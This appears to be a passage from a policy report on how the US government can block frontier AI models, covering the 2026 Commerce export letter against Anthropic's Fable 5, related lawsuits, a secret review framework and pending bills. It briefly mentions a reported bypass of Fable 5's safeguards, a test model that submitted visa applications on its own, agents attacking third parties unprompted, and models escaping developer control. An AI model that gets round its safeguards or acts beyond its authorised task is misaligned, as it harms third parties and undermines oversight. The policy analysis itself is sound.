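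The benchmarks cover only cyber operations. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although both Anthropic and OpenAI put biological weapons on their own lists of risks.

Trump also ruled out licensing in the order's section on frontier models, which authorizes no mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But this limit covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce already had broad powers over exports, so its action on June 12 was compatible with the order's wording, though hardly with its spirit.

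### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing for defensive work. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

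Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared this workaround could help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the report to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted about 24 hours later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use two of its models anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

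Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but the letter didn't describe a test that other companies could apply to themselves.

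On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

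Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these changes satisfied Commerce. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was especially unclear what Anthropic had done about foreign users, the ostensible subject of the letter. Four weeks after the president disclaimed any preclearance requirement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

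### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can control a new item by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter. In the letter, BIS privately notifies one company that certain transactions now need a license. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment.

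BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and broader public restrictions often follow. The June letter was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The models had been under no export restriction, and the letter barred Anthropic from offering them to any foreigner without permission.

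Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation requiring a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a much stronger basis for restricting customers in Russia than in Canada.

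The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which covers foreign nationals who are not permanent residents. If an engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled chip designs in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and it is unclear whether a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt has received any technology.

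Commerce had taken the opposite position on other software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of a program is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code behind it. The customer sends a request and receives a result, while the program stays with the provider. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

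A Fable 5 user likewise never sees the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two further obstacles to treating access as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it.

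The government can reasonably point to distillation, which lets a rival extract some of the technology through access alone. The object code exclusion weakens this argument because BIS already tolerates a similar risk under it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a different argument the government could make. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and some of a model's answers could meet that definition, for example by helping someone use controlled software for cyberattacks. This argument would support a control on dangerous answers, but most of what people ask Fable 5 is harmless. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak for anything narrower to work. The legal question therefore depends on technical facts that the two sides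 disputed.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power now. Legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt, so the bill is weak evidence by itself, but Commerce's own opinions support the same conclusion.

Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the weights, which are plainly technology. But customers never receive the weights, so the control would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that the government might have needed some of those researchers to fix the problem.

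### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators, depended on Anthropic's models and had employees in Canada. It sued the US government in Washington on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

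According to Rasser, Legion argued that no law the government might cite authorized the directive. Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February. Legion also relied on the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials".

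Challenging the government's authority made tactical sense because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. A company therefore has little chance of winning by arguing only that Commerce weighed the evidence badly.

Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains, so no court decided any of this. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but she is right that the legal question remains open, and Commerce could send another such letter.

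In a separate dispute that did reach judgment, a lawsuit forced the government to produce the record on which it had acted. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company had sought limits on military use of its models. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in late August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, and NPR expected the government to fight the ruling.

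That case took about six months. An order that lasts 18 days can easily be over before a judge sees the evidence for it.

### A real danger or an arbitrary act

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defense of the June letter. He said a company trusted by both sides had shown that people could get around the model's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export law after Anthropic refused.

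If that account is accurate, officials could not responsibly have waited for Congress, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 and a bypass can spread online within hours. They eased the restriction after two weeks and lifted it a few days later, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which is roughly how an emergency power should work.

Anthropic disputes the danger. It says the researchers found only minor flaws, which less capable models could also find, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single attack demonstrated. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and the government has published no evidence that would let anyone check its claims.

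The letter's scope is also puzzling. The concern was with Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter cut off access to Mythos 5 for organizations that Anthropic had already vetted and that were using it to find and repair weaknesses. This did nothing about the bypass, and those defenders lost two weeks of work.

Critics suspected retaliation because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. The report that prompted the order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power but also competes with it. Rasser objects that one company's private warning could lead the government to shut down another company's product, with no public sign that anyone independent had checked the warning.

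Some evidence goes against the retaliation theory. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Officials were therefore restraining Anthropic's main rival too, though by request rather than by legal order.

On the available evidence, nobody outside the government can say how dangerous the bypass was, but the procedure is easier to judge. Commerce had published no standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model, and it gave no public explanation afterward. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever someone finds a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so a developer could not rule this out.

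Anthropic had accepted the principle of a government veto. Amodei's essay calling for a power to block dangerous models appeared two days before the letter. The company objected that this power should come from a statute, with a fair process and a technical basis.

### Allied users

The shutdown applied to allies and adversaries alike. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) gives the examples of a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin, who all lost access together. British customers were cut off even though Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

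Allied defenders also had to wait longer than American ones. Only American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners in Project Glasswing.

IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the episode prompted talk of a "kill switch" and calls for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks this reaction goes too far. He argues that the US government may have had a legitimate security concern or may have overreacted, but was not deliberately targeting Europe or any other ally. Americans lost access as well, which supports his view.

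However, a hospital in Lyon planning its software cares less about Washington's motives than about the interruption. A buyer can't easily protect itself against a decision made in one day under an unpublished standard. It can keep a second supplier, but Rasser warns that this supplier may well be Chinese, because Chinese models are cheaper and approaching the frontier. If so, the order hurt the coalition of democracies that Amodei wants to build, since members would rely on American technology that Washington could withdraw without consulting them.

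### A voluntary framework that stayed secret

OpenAI called the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, Yicai, 2026) reports that, for a time, government employees individually approved the customers who could use the model. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that in late July it was still uncertain what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

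The framework was due on August 1. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. On August 4, officials went through it with more than ten companies in a closed meeting. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

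Officials told the companies that the reviews would exclude open-weight models for now. That leaves out models that criminals can run without any supervision, including the cheap ones that Britain's NCSC later linked to the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used and why it had restricted Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the program was voluntary in name only, because a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk. The events of June support her view, since they showed every developer that a letter could follow a refusal. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether a company that delays a release does so willingly.

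By August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* was asserting that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize current practice. Neither lists the blocked models. The well-documented cases are the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, so "regularly" may overstate the frequency. It may also understate it, because companies that depend on officials' goodwill have little reason to disclose that officials asked them to wait.

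In a September letter, ARI (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signers included the progressive Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and the procedure. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage, since a start-up can't prepare for a test that only its competitors have seen. The framework was still secret the day after the letter, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*.

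### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September the White House turned to public promises and reached an accord with six companies. The accord had four commitments but set no dates for them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce it in court.

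On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry the accord forward. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but discussed no new laws or rules. They had already warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated", without naming a penalty. Their first case involved an Anthropic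 test model that had submitted visa applications.

Emil Michael, a vice chair and senior Pentagon official, is responsible for building the system through which companies will report incidents. He earlier called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He may run the system fairly, but Anthropic would have good reason to worry about how he might use a candid report.

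*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the task force and the companies agreed on in early December.

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
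| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies signed the accord only about three months before the first deadline, and Congress would struggle to hold hearings in that time. But the promises remain voluntary, and the accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise without anyone having examined a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in the Gujarat pollution study.

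### What speed gained and what it cost

Lutnick's letter came one day after Amazon's warning, and a capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by less than 1 percent in a day. No legislature can act nearly that fast. Within 18 days the government had also obtained a stronger filter and a promise of earlier access to future models. It is unknown whether the government's action prevented an attack.

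The loss of predictability mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Legion told the court that losing the model threatened its survival. Developers still can't predict what would make officials stop a release, so they can't design for it, and their safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House. That gives an administration influence over companies on matters well beyond safety.

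The government also learned less than it could have. It had examined Fable 5 before launch but published no findings, so there was no agreed baseline for judging Amazon's report three days later. When the controls ended, it did not publicly explain what the bypass could do or why the fix was good enough, so the next official to receive such a warning will have little more to go on than Lutnick did.

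A decision made overnight will inevitably lose some accuracy, but the government could have avoided the secrecy and the lack of review. It could have issued the same letter on June 12 and published its reasons, with sensitive details removed, by the end of the month. ARI proposes that an emergency order take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. Under that rule, Commerce could still have acted that Friday evening, but by Monday it would have had to start justifying the order to a judge or let it lapse.

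Executive action is also easy to undo. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of advanced models under export control, and Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A later president could drop the June order, the secret framework and the Super Intelligence Force just as quickly, or use them much more aggressively, without approval from Congress.

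## Laws that would let government block a model

Congress could pass a statute giving the government power to block a model. The statute would limit that power and make it harder for the next president to discard. Several bills would do this, but none has become law. The options range from fining developers that break the rules to requiring a license before every release. They differ in what the government and the developer must each prove, and in whether the model stays available while they resolve a dispute.

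### Fines and lawsuits

Penalizing a developer after a violation is the mildest option. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that failed to publish a safety framework or hire the required evaluator could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The US attorney general, or the attorney general of a participating state, would have to sue and prove the violation, and the developer could appeal as in any civil case. State laws are much more lenient, capping the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

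A fine of $1 million a day may not deter a large company, since a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. Anthropic favors scaling penalties with global revenue and raising them for repeat offenders. Fines work fairly well for duties such as publishing a report, where a late correction is still useful, but they don't take a dangerous model out of use.

Liability lets the victims sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they must show that the developer was probably careless and that its carelessness caused their losses. American judges sometimes express carelessness as an inequality, which comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge:

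B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a $2 million filter would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage. P × L is then $10 million, so leaving out the filter is negligent. With AI, a court would have trouble determining P, which the developer itself often can't estimate.

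Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a draft by Senate negotiators would give AI companies a legal duty of care. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would cover attacks that nobody told an AI agent to carry out, as in the Hugging Face incident.

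Lawsuits over harm caused by AI can take years, and either side can appeal. The developer may also be unable to pay for the damage. A company worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, even if it causes $500 billion in damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) suggests adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has the money.

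### Orders from a court

An agency can also ask a judge to stop a model. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could sue only over listed violations. Most of these are failures to report or to arrange a proper outside evaluation, but a finding of significant catastrophic risk also counts. If the agency proved a violation, the court could fine the developer or bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the court could restrict a model already in use. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and the developer could challenge the remedy through an expedited review.

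Going to court can be quick. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Microsoft from buying the game company Activision Blizzard. A judge temporarily blocked the deal the next day and ruled for Microsoft four weeks later. For emergencies, Anthropic suggests provisional restrictions that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

Limiting the agency to listed violations causes more trouble than the courts do. If Amazon's warning about Fable 5 had arrived under such a law, with Anthropic's reports complete and its evaluator satisfied, the agency could not have acted on its own judgment that the model was dangerous. It would have had to wait for the evaluator or Anthropic to revise the risk assessment, so a private body would in effect have decided whether the government had a case. The limit protects companies from officials' hunches and grudges, but it also keeps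 officials from responding to new evidence. Congress could reduce the problem by adding to the list, for example, a serious bypass that government testers have reproduced.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions are narrower than those in the June framework, which required a "significant" risk but not an imminent one, and also listed automated research as a source of risk.

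"Imminent" can describe either the attack or the danger of one. Someone using a model to make a pathogen might need a year, so if the attack has to be imminent, the government must wait for most of that year before it can act. The July FRONTIER bill avoided this by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Under that definition, the danger has to exist now, but the deaths could come much later.

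The amount of proof a law requires matters as much as its wording. If a delay would cost C and an attack would cost H, blocking the model is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of an attack by more than C/H. For example, if a 45-day delay would cost $500 million and an attack would do $50 billion of damage, blocking is worthwhile if it reduces that probability by more than 1 percentage point. A law that required the government to show that an attack was more likely than not would set the threshold about fifty times too high. It makes more sense to require proof of facts that officials can test, such as what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

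### Orders from an agency

With an agency order, the government stops the model first and defends its decision afterward. The most detailed example is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that would give this power to the secretary of commerce.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there isn't time.
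2. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order by making a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
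5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could face ten years in prison.

This is a great improvement on the June letter to Anthropic because the secretary would have to give reasons, say what would end the restriction, and send Congress a copy within three days. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. An order that lasted 18 days, as the June restrictions did, could therefore end without review. The secretary would also defend the order at a hearing decided by the secretary or an officer the secretary had chosen. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit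 would protect developers much better.

The same section would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have ruled out another export letter like the one in June, although an administration could have tried to justify one on other grounds, such as espionage.

A developer can obey a shutdown order only if it has a way to shut its model down. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would therefore require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

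### Licenses before release

Under licensing, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and the model stays off the market until the regulator agrees, so the regulator can block a model by doing nothing. A developer whose application fails can usually appeal, but it can't sell the model while it waits. How long approval takes depends largely on how well staffed the regulator is. If a company released four models a year and each waited 45 days for approval, its newest finished model would be off the market for about half the year.

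Licensing also needs a definition of "safe enough". Aviation has one, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. Without a good standard, a regulator might approve any model that passed a weak test, or block every model whose dangers it could not rule out.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more gradual approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that deploying a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, officials would then use the results to recommend standards and licensing requirements. Collecting evidence before designing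 a license is sensible, but Congress would have to legislate twice.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go beyond licensing by banning superintelligent models regardless of their test results. His September bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*.

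### The three proposals of December 2026

The leading proposals are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
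|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each advanced model's release | Safety standards set by the government |
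| How the government blocks a model | Power to block dangerous models | Withholding approval | Commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous release |

The July FRONTIER bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Every developer of such a model had to publish basic safety information and report incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needed a safety framework and annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also had to hire a licensed verification organization. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

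The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which is the biggest change since July. The earlier bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in their summary. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is no longer a formal sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

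The July bill narrowed the preemption in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) thought the draft's sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. In a later statement carried by Capitol Releases, he praised the July bill as the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he still wanted some flaws fixed.

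In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on December 3, adds a licensing requirement.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one that would have government staff test models before companies use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a growth limit, CAISI would have to choose a measure of capability, and in 2026 the existing measures gave conflicting results on whether progress had accelerated.

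The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. Meanwhile, the commerce secretary could halt a model before the act's evaluators and safety standards were in place. Evidence of danger would have to come from developers, volunteer testers or competitors, much as it did in June. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency power as a "targeted" one for serious and immediate danger. Without agreed tests, a secretary would have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as such a danger.

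### Models beyond the government's reach

The power to block an open-weight model does little once its developer has published it. Under the July House of Representatives text, a blocking order would have covered modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would have bound the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. But a stranger who had already downloaded the model would not have been bound and could have kept running it.

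The government could still forbid publication in advance. This suggests treating open and hosted models differently. Congress could require a license to publish the weights of a very capable model and rely on emergency orders for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw. Developers of open models would call this unfair, and it would most burden companies that compete with closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The difference would be justified only for models whose misuse could be catastrophic.

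Foreign models are harder to block. Congress can regulate a foreign company's business in the United States, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China. If foreign developers are six months behind, blocking an American model delays the danger by about six months.

Software companies can use that time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The time is less useful against biological weapons. Anthropic's framework recommends stockpiles, stronger infrastructure and better emergency response because they help wherever a dangerous model comes from, but it warns that the most important of these measures take years to build. Governments would have to start on them well before there was a model to block.

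A license that applies only to release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, doesn't by itself prevent harm from a model its developer is still using in-house. The July FRONTIER bill let the secretary restrict development and internal use as well, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use or release.

To block a dangerous model, officials have to know what is happening inside the company. The July bill required only the largest developers to have an evaluator with a duty to warn the government, so the secretary could have stopped a smaller developer's internal model but might not have heard about the danger in time. Incident reports help, but they come after something has gone wrong. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators are the best answer, if the government can hire enough of them.

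### Favoritism, capture and delay

An administration could use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked. The July bill gave the final decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee who could overrule the under secretary for AI security and would also have appointed that official. This arrangement would not have stopped a president from pressing for an order against a critic.

But rejecting the bills would not remove the danger. The Center for American Progress argues that President Trump has already taken control of frontier releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". A statute that required written reasons, expiry dates and court review would limit the president, but only if it also closed off other ways to control releases, as the July bill would. Otherwise, officials could use whichever power had the fewest conditions.

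A regulator may also grow too friendly with the companies and never block anything. Court review doesn't help much, because companies have no reason to appeal lenient decisions. Liability and state law offer some protection, since victims and state attorneys general can act even when the federal regulator won't. This is a good reason not to let federal approval protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic also holds that complying with the federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity under state law.

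Delay also harms people, including defenders of computer systems, such as those who lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The July bill would have let the secretary restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access, or make a restriction depend on whether particular safeguards were in place. A hospital's security team could then have kept a model that the public could not use. A mistaken order would still harm ordinary users, such as a small company that had built its product on the blocked model, but it would do much less harm than one that blocked everyone.

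### The case for having no such regulator

Some people think government should not have this power. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, and that government should deal with harms as they appear. He also argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents many of the best outcomes.

Critics of licensing add that regulators have a stronger incentive to block dangerous products than to approve useful ones. An official who approves a dangerous product may have to explain it to Congress, but one who delays a useful product rarely hears from the people it would have helped. A 1962 law required American drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than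 half and that patients gained little in return. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would leave the most powerful models in the hands of governments and a few companies, which could then dominate everyone else. He would regulate what people do with AI and leave development open. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also worry that restricting models would concentrate power and make society depend on a few systems that could all fail.

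A rule against publishing model weights would certainly also face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export license before publishing encryption software. A federal district court held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. People can't read model weights as they read source code, so courts might well decide differently about AI.

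These arguments are strongest against requiring a license for every release. An emergency order lets developers release models by default, and it expires unless the government can justify keeping it. Thierer's preference for dealing with harms as they appear also assumes society can recover from them, which is reasonable for most software but less so for a pathogen. Howard's concern about concentrated power is harder to answer, because a frontier law would give a small group of officials authority over a handful of companies that are already very powerful.

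Opponents can also point out that temporary powers tend to last. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The July bill set no limit on how many times the secretary could renew a 90-day order. It required a new finding for each renewal, but requiring a vote of Congress after the second or third renewal would be a stronger protection.

### Prospects in the new Congress

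The FRONTIER bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. The sponsors of this and the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them in January.

Democrats will then control both houses, which should help, since nearly all the sponsors of the three main proposals are Democrats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so any of these bills would need considerable Republican support. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, while Hawley and Moran have sponsored other bills that would restrict models. Trump would also have to accept limits on a power that his administration now uses almost without restriction.

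CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviewed state bills through June 2026, found that bills resembling existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had made little progress. Congress is therefore probably more likely to pass mandatory testing with a short emergency power than full licensing. But the political mood has changed quickly. In June the main House proposal would have overridden state laws on model development, and by December none of the three leading proposals would override a stronger state law.

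## Controls on the supply of AI chips

An American law that blocks dangerous models would not stop a Chinese developer from training one in China. The main American tool for slowing that developer down is export controls, which bar sending certain items to certain countries or people without a government license. Since 2022 the United States has applied these controls to advanced AI chips and to more of the machines that make them. Amodei's coalition of democracies also depends on these controls.

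### Why chips are the point of control

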